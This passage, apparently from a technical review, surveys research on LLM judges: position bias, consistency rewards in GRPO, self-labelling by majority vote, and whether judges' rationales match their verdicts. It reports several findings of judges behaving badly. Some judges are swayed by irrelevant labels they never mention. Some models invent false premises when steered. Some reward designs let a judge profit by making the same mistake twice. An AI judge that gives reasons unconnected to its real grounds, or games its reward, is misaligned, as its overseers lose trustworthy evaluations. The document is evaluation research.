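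Swapping two responses usually changes their labels as well as their positions. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two effects separately on a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. On JudgeBench, the judge kept its choice in 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed.

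**Repeated sampling.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges decide five times whether a response met a criterion, then measured agreement as the fraction of the ten pairs of verdicts that matched. If four verdicts are "true" and one is "false", six pairs match, so the agreement is 0.6.

They also gave the judges conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules and counted the verdicts that stayed the same under all three. A very high score on this test isn't necessarily good, because judges should reject some borderline responses under the conservative rule that they would accept under the permissive one.

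*FairJudge* gives an example of inconsistent pointwise and pairwise verdicts from DeepSeek-V3, which judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers reducing waste. The model gave them 6 and 8 when it scored them separately, but called them a tie when it compared them directly. The opposite case, with equal scores but a clear winner, can be reasonable, since a whole-number scale may be too coarse to show a small difference.

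**Chains of comparisons.** A judge's verdicts form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that guessed at random on all three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four of its comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Cycles were generally more common when the compared models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced more of them.

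Both judges are now old, but pairwise training still doesn't directly prevent cycles, since it rewards each pair separately. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to reduce cycles with six different prompts had little success. Its own method represents a judge's preferences as a network of wins and losses, and uses the network to remove contradictory ones from the training data. Fixed pointwise scores, like those of a scalar reward model, can't form a cycle.

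Changing a response's length is a difficult way to test whether a judge is consistent, because the longer version often contains more information, which can justify a different verdict. Changes to headings, bullet points or bold text are easier to interpret.

### Consistency without accuracy

A pointwise judge that gives every response a 7 is perfectly stable, because its scores don't depend on order, sampling or format and never form a cycle. But the scores are useless, because they don't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A pairwise judge that always picks the longer response would also pass most of the tests, failing only when the length of a response changed.

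Zhang, Li and colleagues found a milder version of this with real judges. They compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings were more stable in seven of eight settings, both over repeated calls and under different decision rules. Ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but more accurate in three of four with a smaller Qwen judge.

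It therefore helps to report consistency and accuracy together, for example as the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. If a judge is right on a share $a_1$ of pairs in one order, $a_2$ in the other and $c$ in both, then

$$\text{share right in exactly one order} = a_1 + a_2 - 2c$$

When every output contains a readable verdict, this is also the share of pairs on which the verdict flips.

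### J1's results in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues tested their J1 judges on PPE Correctness with the responses in both orders. The last column gives flips for pairwise judges and ties for pointwise judges.

| Judge | Right in first order | Right in second order | Right in both | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise 8B, untrained | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise 8B, one random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
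| Pairwise 8B, both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise 8B, consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pairwise 70B, both orders | 72.9% | 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Pointwise 8B | n/a | n/a | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| Pointwise 70B | n/a | n/a | 65.0% | 13.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter judge trained with a consistency reward is right about 58% of the time in each order, but it is right in both orders on only 43.9% of pairs. That 43.9% is between the 34% expected if its two verdicts on a pair were independent and the roughly 58% expected if order had no effect. The judge would flip on 49% of pairs in the first case and never in the second.

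A judge can have position bias and still be nearly as accurate in one order as in the other. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always chooses the first response is right 50% of the time in each order, even though swapping the responses changes every verdict.

Training on both orders instead of one made almost no difference here. The consistency reward did reduce flips, but it didn't improve average accuracy, which went from 58.8% to 58.3%. By the formula above, the share of pairs that the judge got right in exactly one order fell from 39.4% to 28.8%. The share it got right in both rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8 points, from 21.5% to 27.3%. The judge had become more consistent in its mistakes as well as in its correct verdicts. (The 39.4% is slightly higher than the reported 36.8% of flips, probably because some outputs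 had no readable verdict.)

The results on JudgeBench also suggest that some position bias remained. The judge trained on both orders was right 63.1% of the time in the first order and 51.4% in the second. With the consistency reward, it was right 52.3% of the time in the first order and 64.6% in the second, so the gap was about as large but in the opposite direction. Even so, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%.

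Even without a consistency reward, the larger judge changed its verdict less often than any of the small pairwise judges when the responses switched places. A judge that can find the error in a response should be less influenced by the response's position.

### Why ties replace flips

A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its verdict. If it can't tell two responses apart, it may give them the same score, which produces a tie. A pairwise judge with no option to call a tie has to choose one, and its choice can then depend on the order in which they appear.

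The small pointwise judge is about as accurate as the pairwise judge, although its results look much better than the pairwise judge's 43.9%. It chose correctly on 53.8% of pairs, tied on 9.4%, and chose the wrong response on 36.8%. Breaking the ties at random would make it right on 58.5% of pairs, close to the pairwise judge's average of 58.3% in a single order.

The judges differ mainly in how often they reach a clear decision. The pointwise judge gives different scores on 90.6% of pairs and is right on 59% of those. The pairwise judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 71.3% of pairs and is right on 62% of those. Pointwise judging is therefore more useful when every pair needs a result, while pairwise judging in both orders gives fewer but slightly more accurate labels.

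A program can treat flips like ties. Raychev and colleagues train a policy using a judge that compares each pair of responses in both orders, and they discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. The pairs they keep may not have two matching verdicts, because an unreadable verdict counts as zero and so doesn't cancel a readable one.

A finer scoring scale would produce fewer ties, but tiny differences in score may only be noise. Averaging several scores also reduces ties, and at least it uses more evidence.

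### Rewards for being right in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues' consistency reward is 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. If the judge is right with probability $p$ in one order and $q$ in the other, and the two verdicts are sampled independently, the expected reward is $pq$. With a separate reward for each correct verdict, the expected reward depends on the sum $p + q$ instead.

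This reward favours improvement in the weaker order. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, raising $q$ by one percentage point increases $pq$ by 0.009, while raising $p$ by one point increases it by 0.003. With the ordinary reward, both improvements would count equally.

Raychev and colleagues had their judge write eight assessments of each pair in each order. Each correct verdict earned a reward of 1, plus another 1 if most verdicts were correct in both orders. GRPO then compared the assessments for each order separately.

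This bonus had almost no effect, because it doubled all the correct rewards in a group. Take a group of four rollouts, two of them correct:

| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| With the bonus | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

GRPO's normalization removes the doubling, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Raychev and colleagues point this out and don't credit the bonus with any of their judge's improvement. The average reward can still rise during training as more groups earn the bonus, which could make the bonus look effective.

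Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the doubling, but the larger updates would go to pairs that the judge already gets mostly right in both orders, where they are least useful.

Putting both orders into one group would not save this particular bonus either, because every correct rollout in the larger group would still earn the same amount. The bonus has to differ between correct rollouts in the same group. One way is to match each rollout with a single rollout from the other order:

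| Matched pair | First order | Second order | Reward in first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 2 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The advantages in the first order are now +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the bonus still has an effect, but it is a noisy signal. The second rollout gets a lower advantage than the first because its independently sampled partner was wrong. The second rollout's reasoning may have been just as good as the first's.

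*MJ1* (2026), which trains a judge for tasks that combine text and images, reduces this problem by reusing part of each rollout. The training program copies the judge's earlier reasoning, swaps the responses and all references to them, and has the judge write only the evaluation and scores again. This makes the reward depend more on that rollout's reasoning and takes less computation than generating a whole new assessment. However, the judge wrote the copied reasoning after seeing the original order, so any position bias in it can carry over.

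*MJ1* pools the original and swapped versions in one group of 64. It skips any example where all the original verdicts are wrong, so the judge can't earn reward from correct formatting alone.

### Treating both orders as one starting state

Pooling rollouts from both orders into one GRPO group can help even with an ordinary reward for correct verdicts. Suppose a judge sees a pair four times in each order and always picks the response shown first. Its four verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. If each order is its own group, every advantage is zero, so GRPO gives no signal against this position bias. In a pooled group, the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

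Xu and colleagues build their method on this idea. They call it Equivalent Initial State GRPO, because it treats both orders of a pair as the same starting point. The judge writes 16 assessments in each order, and each assessment's advantage is the sum of two parts:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(\text{both orders})}{\text{std}(\text{both orders})} + \frac{r - \text{mean}(\text{this order})}{\text{std}(\text{this order})}$$

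The first part compares the assessment with all 32 assessments of the pair, and the second with the 16 in the same order. For a smaller example, suppose that three of four verdicts are right in one order and one of four in the other:

| Verdict | Pooled part | Within-order part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the stronger order | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, in the stronger order | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
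| Right, in the weaker order | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, in the weaker order | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

A correct verdict gets the largest positive advantage when the responses appear in the order that the judge usually gets wrong. The program updates the judge on the order used for that verdict, because the correct label changes from A to B when the responses swap places.

Xu and colleagues trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on about 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics and reading comprehension questions. They compared several ways of handling the order in which the two answers are presented. Accuracy here means being right in both orders, and consistency means choosing the same answer in both.

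| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| One order per pair, labels balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Both orders separately, same training time | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Both orders separately, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
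| Pooled advantage only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| Pooled and within-order advantages | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

The full method did best on all four measures, while the pooled advantage alone barely improved the judge. One possible reason is that the pooled advantage depends on both how good an assessment is and how hard the judge finds that order. A rollout can get a high advantage mainly because it came from the easier order. The within-order part corrects for this.

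The lead is more convincing on ReasoningJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues built from 1,483 pairs, than on JudgeBench, where a lead of 4.9 points amounts to only 17 pairs. The method also needs a fairly large group of assessments. With 16 in total instead of 32, its accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 40.9%, no better than ordinary GRPO with 32 assessments and balanced labels.

Some of the added consistency was again in wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, the judge chose the wrong response in both orders on 19.7% of pairs before training and 24.3% after. The share it got right in both orders rose more, by 7.7 points.

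### Rewarding agreement itself

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also pool the two orders, but add a reward for agreement. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The program then matches each rollout with one from the other order, and both earn another 1 if they choose the same response, or −1 if they don't. Leaving aside small rewards for length and format, the totals are:

| The two matched verdicts | Reward for each | Total |
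|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 and −2 | −2 |
| Both wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Two wrong verdicts therefore earn more than one right and one wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem gains by making the same mistake in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues' reward avoids this, since two wrong verdicts earn nothing.

The method often improved both accuracy and consistency. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 50.4% with plain GRPO to 60.1%, and consistency from 62.6% to 70.0%. But for the larger Qwen3-32B on the same test, consistency rose from 74.2% to 75.2% while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.4%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders also fell, from 45.1% to 43.4%.

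The two parts of the method worked better together than separately. For the Llama judge on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, consistency was 80.6% with plain GRPO, 83.1% with only the agreement reward, 84.2% with only the pooled advantage and 88.0% with both.

On MT-Bench, raising the weight of the agreement reward from 0.5 to 2 increased consistency from 86.4% to 88.6% but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%. These differences are small, but developers who tune the weight for consistency alone would choose the less accurate judge.

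### Making scores and choices agree

*FairJudge* tries to make pointwise scores and pairwise choices agree. Its training data comes from existing records of judgments, and its largest version starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images. Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on written assessments teaches the judge to follow explicit scoring criteria.
2. Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer judgments that don't depend on order, length or formatting.
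3. GRPO uses pointwise and pairwise versions of the same material, with what the paper calls a consistency reward.

After all three stages, the judge's scores agreed with its pairwise choices in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the starting model. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 52.9%. About a third of the judge's verdicts still conflicted, even though the test examples came from the same data pipeline as the separate examples used for training.

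The reward does not compare the judge's scores with its choices, so it does not penalise contradictions between them. For a pairwise choice, the judge earns 2 if the choice fits the reference scores and 0 otherwise. For a pointwise score, it earns 2 minus the distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. If the reference scores are 9 and 7, a judge could score both responses 8, earning 1 for each, and then earn 2 for choosing the first, even though it had scored them equally.

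Consistency can still improve, because a judge that matches the reference scores in both formats will also agree with itself. This reward is safer than one for agreement alone, since a judge can't earn it by making the same mistake in both formats. But because it doesn't reward agreement directly, the gain from 60.6% to 65.5% is not evidence that doing so works.

GRPO's effect on accuracy is clearer. On a test with human labels, the full judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% without the GRPO stage and 69.6% for the starting model. The paper does not break down the gain in consistency by stage, so it could have come mostly from the first two stages.

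### Using the judge's majority as the label

Some methods go further and replace the reference verdict with the judge's own most common answer. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, have the judge assess each pair eight times and combine the result with labels from earlier in training:

1. Count a verdict for response A as −1 and a verdict for response B as +1, and average the eight current verdicts.
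2. Average the labels that the method gave this pair earlier in training.
3. Add the two averages. A negative total makes A the label, a positive total makes B the label, and a total of zero means no label.

Suppose three current verdicts favour A and five favour B, for an average of +0.25. If the earlier labels were A, A and B, their average is −0.33. The two averages sum to −0.08, so the label is A, even though most of the current verdicts favour B.

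Each verdict then gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A matching verdict can get another 0.1 if its rationale is among the most similar to the others in the group. This bonus has the same weakness as majority voting, because eight rationales can all repeat the same false claim.

The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
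|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human labels | 70.7 |
| GRPO with human labels | 72.5 |
| GRPO with the current majority as the label | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the bonus for similar rationales | 72.2 |
| Full ConsistRM | 73.5 |

The full method beat GRPO with human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points across four base models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the method's labels alone gave slightly worse results than training on human labels, but adding the bonus for similar rationales offset that loss. Removing the earlier labels from the full method lowered the average to 70.4, below the untrained model's.

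ConsistRM also made a smaller judge more reliable when the order of the responses was swapped. Qwen3-4B was right in both orders on 50.0% of JudgeBench pairs before training, 51.1% after GRPO with human labels and 56.1% after ConsistRM. On RewardBench, the figures were 69.7%, 71.4% and 74.2%.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training data, although they describe the training as free of human labels. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's trial verdicts matched the human label. The reward didn't use those labels, but someone with only unlabelled pairs couldn't select the data this way.

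### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the judge has only a 30% chance of being right on a pair. If its eight verdicts are independent, the majority will be wrong about 81% of the time, tied 14% of the time and right 6% of the time. In a typical group, six verdicts are wrong and two are right. If the majority verdict is used as the label, the six wrong verdicts each receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, while the two correct ones receive a reward of −1 and an advantage of −1.73. The update therefore makes correct verdicts on this pair less likely, and the judge becomes more consistent as a result.

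Earlier labels help if the current majority is a temporary mistake, but they make the mistake harder to correct if the judge was wrong from the beginning.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the labels nevertheless became more accurate. Their agreement with the human labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 steps. Most of the labels were right from the beginning, and learning from those pairs probably helped the judge correct its verdicts on others.

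Liang and colleagues also retrained the judge without the pairs whose labels conflicted with the human ones. The average score fell only from 73.5 to 73.3, which they attribute to the small share of wrong labels late in training, about 9.5%. Because they removed these pairs instead of correcting them, the experiment doesn't show how much the judge would gain from corrected labels.

As with human labels, systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. If a judge usually prefers longer responses, there may be few correct labels to counter that bias, and the judge would become more consistent and agree more with its own labels as the bias got stronger. Testing the judge on a small set of pairs with independent reference verdicts, including some in which the shorter response is better, would reveal the problem.

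## Testing whether the stated reasons are sound

A judge can pick the right response in both orders and still give a bad reason for its choice. Accuracy and consistency scores can't detect this because they depend only on verdicts. Researchers therefore test the stated reasons separately, using tests that measure several different things.

### Four questions about one flawed proof

Suppose a policy has to prove that $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 8 for every positive odd number $n$. It writes:

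1. Let $n = 2k + 1$, where $k$ is at least 1.
2. Then $n^2 - 1 = (n-1)(n+1)$. Both factors are even, so the product is divisible by 4.
3. The product is also divisible by 2. Since 4 × 2 = 8, it is divisible by 8.

The statement is true, but the proof is invalid. Step 3 fails because a number can be divisible by both 4 and 2 without being divisible by 8, as 12 is. Step 1 has a smaller fault. It leaves out $n = 1$, which takes one line to repair because $1^2 - 1 = 0$ is divisible by 8. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark both kinds of fault in model-written proofs. They call the kind in step 3 a fatal error and the kind in step 1 a recoverable error.

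Here are four possible judgments of this proof:

| Rationale | Verdict | Does it imply the verdict? | Is the fault real? | Is the fault decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 is wrong, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 2 but not by 8 | Invalid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step 2 is wrong, since $(n-1)(n+1)$ equals $n^2 + 1$ | Invalid | Yes | No | No |
| Step 1 leaves out $n = 1$ | Invalid | Yes | Yes | No |
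| Step 3 is wrong, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 2 but not by 8 | Valid | No | Yes | Yes |

An outcome-only reward would give 1 to each of the first three judgments and 0 to the last, although the last one found the fatal error.

The text of a rationale doesn't show whether it influenced the verdict. A judge might reject a proof because it looks too short, then find an error in step 3 while writing its explanation. A judge that rejected the proof because of that error would write the same rationale.

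### What "faithfulness" means in different papers

For judges, it is useful to call a rationale faithful if its claims about the response are true and support the verdict. Other papers use the word differently:

- **The reasons imply the verdict.** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, want a judge's reasons to lead necessarily to its final choice, and call this logical faithfulness.
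- **The reasons match the model's internal process.** The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. It points out that a reward model that sees only text can't tell real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards.
- **The model mentions what swayed it.** Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to questions, such as a professor's opinion. When that opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training.
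- **The judge notices broken reasoning.** In *C2-Faith* (2026), the word concerns the solution being judged. The benchmark tests whether judges detect a step that doesn't follow from the one before.

A judge could therefore be faithful by one paper's definition but not by another's. If it rejects the flawed proof because of step 1 and says so, its explanation accurately describes how it reached the verdict, but the reason itself is wrong.

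### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a judge's rationale supports its verdict. The benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better response or a tie on each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and explained each choice. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs.

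The researchers showed annotators 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the two responses, and asked them which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong (it disagreed with the human preference), the annotators identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%. Most of the rest were too unclear to tell. As a control, the annotators read 75 rationales written by people and identified the writer's preference from 99% of them.

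A coherent rationale is little evidence that the verdict is right. An automatic check on a larger set of rationales also supports this. It recovered the judge's own verdict from 65.8% of the rationales for wrong verdicts, not far below the average of about 72% for all verdicts. The rationales for wrong verdicts differed more clearly in content, covering 21–23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36–39% for correct verdicts.

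Coherence is still worth checking, because a rationale that doesn't support its verdict can mislead anyone who reads it. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, measure support by asking whether the verdict would survive the least favourable assumption about everything the rationale leaves open. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each criterion can range from −1 (response B is far better) to 1 (response A is far better). If a rationale establishes that A is far better on correctness but doesn't mention clarity, the worst case for A is

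$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$$

The result is positive, so the rationale supports choosing A no matter how the responses compare on clarity. With the weights reversed, the result would be −0.2, and the rationale would be insufficient. Whether the rationale is sufficient therefore depends on the weights as well as on what the judge wrote.

### Invented faults

Error-free answers offer a simple way to test whether the faults a judge reports are real, because any fault it reports in them is false. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) counts these false complaints under different conditions. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document to check answers against raised the number from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. Telling the judge what the task required lowered it by 3.59 per answer, more than any other single kind of information did.

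A judge with the right information can still report errors that aren't there. The paper also tested a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a source text. When both models had the source, with each claim linked to its evidence, the small model found about as many real errors as a language model (92.7% against 91.5%) and reported a quarter fewer false ones.

### Rationale consistency

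Even when all the reported faults are real, they may not be the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, measure this by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human annotators. They started with 250 comparisons from each of four areas in HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their scores in writing. The procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the human explanation into single points, keeping concrete ones and dropping generic remarks and repetitions. The researchers keep only comparisons with three to seven points.
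2. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, for example five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model compares each human point with each of the judge's reasons and gives the match a score from 0 to 1. A vague reason that doesn't locate the problem gets 0.
4. A program pairs human points with the judge's reasons so that the total score is as high as possible, using each point and each reason at most once.
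5. The total, divided by the number of human points, is the score for that comparison.

The judge's rationale consistency is the average over all $N$ comparisons:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $S_k$ is the best total matching score for comparison $k$ and $H_k$ is its number of human points. One-to-one matching prevents a judge from earning credit for several human points with one broad reason, such as "response A ignores the instructions".

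In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The human annotator prefers response B and says that A leaves out the name "Tips", uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also choose B. o3-mini praises B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that gives the length as fewer than 100 characters. It never counts the characters and matches none of the four human points. o3 points out that A is too long, that A omits the name and that B omits "in advance", so it matches three of the four. Both models would get full marks on accuracy. o3-mini's reasons refer to features of the responses, but those features had little to do with the annotator's choice.

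Across 19 models, rationale consistency generally rose with verdict accuracy, with some large exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. The best models reached only about 0.4. Stronger models have appeared since this February 2026 study, so the best score may now be higher.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean a correct verdict reached for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training. The experiment doesn't test for hidden aims, and o3-mini's weak reasons are not evidence of them.

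### Reasons that the annotators did not write down

A judge may have a good reason that no annotator mentioned. An annotator limited to 50 words has to leave things out when justifying a score, and two careful readers can prefer the same response for different reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' explanations may omit valid justifications. Sun and colleagues point out that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble the reference but rest on false claims.

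Wang and colleagues made three checks on their measure:

- They read 93 randomly chosen comparisons and found that GPT-5's lists of points reflected the original explanations.
- They replaced the model that does the matching. The scores from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.983$).
- They repeated the test on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators. The ranking of the models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

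These checks are good evidence that the measure is stable, but they don't answer the objection. A valid reason that the annotator left out gets no credit, whichever model does the matching. HelpSteer3 has several annotators for each pair, so researchers could measure how many of one annotator's points a second annotator recovers. If annotators also scored about 0.4 against each other, the best judges would already match the annotators as closely as the annotators match one another.

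The formula has other limits. If a judge lists five reasons and the human explanation contains seven points, the highest possible score is 5/7, or about 0.71. False reasons lower the score only if they take the place of true ones. The formula also gives every human point equal weight. If the human reasons for rejecting the flawed proof were the fatal false inference in step 3 and the missing case in step 1, a rationale that mentioned only the missing case would score 0.5, the same as one that mentioned only the false inference.

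The objection is weaker when the decisive fault is known. Kong and colleagues had models judge 888 proofs and used another model to compare their explanations with experts' notes. That second model's assessments matched the experts' 96.7% of the time. Across eleven models, accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the explanation had to be right as well as the verdict. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with inadequate reasons. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error.

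Researchers can also insert the deciding error themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with versions containing one deliberate error. For each correct verdict, they checked whether the judge's rationale identified that error or another relevant difference. On 245 difficult pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales did so 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.4%. The test doesn't use human explanations, so an annotator's omission can't lower a judge's score.

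### Changing a decisive fact

To test whether a stated reason influenced the verdict, researchers can change the fact it refers to and have the judge assess the response again. In the flawed proof, they could replace step 3 with the correct argument that one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8. The judge should then drop its objection to step 3 and accept the proof. If it drops the objection but still rejects the proof, something else was also affecting its verdict.

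Researchers can also use a judge's stated reasons to choose which fact to change. Suppose a judge rejects the original proof only because it leaves out $n = 1$, and the researchers add only that case. If the judge still rejects the proof, now because of step 3, its new verdict is correct, but its first rationale left out a fault that was enough to reject the proof.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) develops this into a general test, though it applies the test to systems that match patients with clinical trials. Each system lists the conditions its decision depends on, the researchers reverse those conditions, and the score is the share of decisions that change. If a patient is ineligible only because the trial requires stage IV cancer, changing the patient's record to stage IV should make the patient eligible. The paper reports that language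 models matched patients reasonably accurately but gave rationales that were unfaithful to their decisions.

Experiments with judges have mostly measured whether the verdict responds to a change:

- *C2-Faith* replaces one step in the middle of a correct mathematical solution with a plausible step that doesn't follow. The judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the type of edit.
- *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changes a number in the middle of a solution but leaves the final answer correct. A judge that checks only the answer would still accept the solution.
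- *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) pairs correct and faulty runs of AI agents that work with patient records. Judges needed to see the responses from the record system to detect errors that the agents' final answers could hide.

A verdict that changes in the right direction shows that the judge responded to the planted fault, but not that its rationale identified the fault. Li and colleagues' test checks both by examining the reasons behind correct verdicts. These experiments also need a control in which nothing changes, because Chua and Evans found that models switched answers about 1–5% of the time from randomness and small differences in the prompt alone.

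### Changing an irrelevant fact

Researchers can also change something that should have no effect on the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories. They attached invented labels to the two texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text, and how often the judge's rationale mentioned the label.

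| Judge | Label | Texts | Change in choices | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

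The first two judges were clearly influenced by the dates but never mentioned them. Qwen3-235B, in the last row, often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the labels barely changed its choices. Whether a judge mentions a factor is therefore an unreliable sign of whether that factor influenced its verdict. These judges are old by late 2026, and the experiment used only 100 pairs of each kind, so the method is more informative now than the exact figures.

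Labels can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software. They showed the judges no labels, true labels, reversed labels or meaningless badges. When reversed labels left the verdict unchanged, they measured whether the explanation had moved towards the label. The paper reports substantial shifts. Both verdicts and explanations became more stable when the judge first wrote notes with quotations and then scored the summaries only from those notes.

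Tapwal and colleagues use this stability as a practical substitute for faithfulness, but a judge could ignore every label and still give bad reasons. Their formal definition has a similar weakness:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the relevant evidence in the texts, $r$ is the ranking and $e$ is the explanation. The condition holds if the explanation adds no information about the ranking beyond what the evidence provides. A judge that wrote the same empty sentence about every pair would satisfy it.

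### Removing the rationale or changing the model's activations

If a judge's verdicts depend on its rationales, removing the rationales should affect the verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give only a verdict. On easier comparisons, most became less consistent. On harder ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed about the same or improved slightly. These strong models may be able to reach their verdicts without writing out their reasons.

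Removing all of a judge's written reasoning doesn't show which part of it mattered, because the judge may perform better just from having room to write before answering. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose when to act, found that disturbing the written reasoning mostly measured the effect of its format. A better test replaces the reasoning with filler text in the same format, so that only the content changes.

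Other researchers examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used them to predict models' final answers to questions before the models had written any reasoning. When the researchers changed the activations to push a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises that led to that answer. In other cases, its premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them.

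*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applies similar methods to 41 judges, changing their activations and recording whether the verdict changes. According to the paper, a reversed verdict shows that the changed activations can influence it, but the judge may have relied on something else to reach its original verdict.

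## Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

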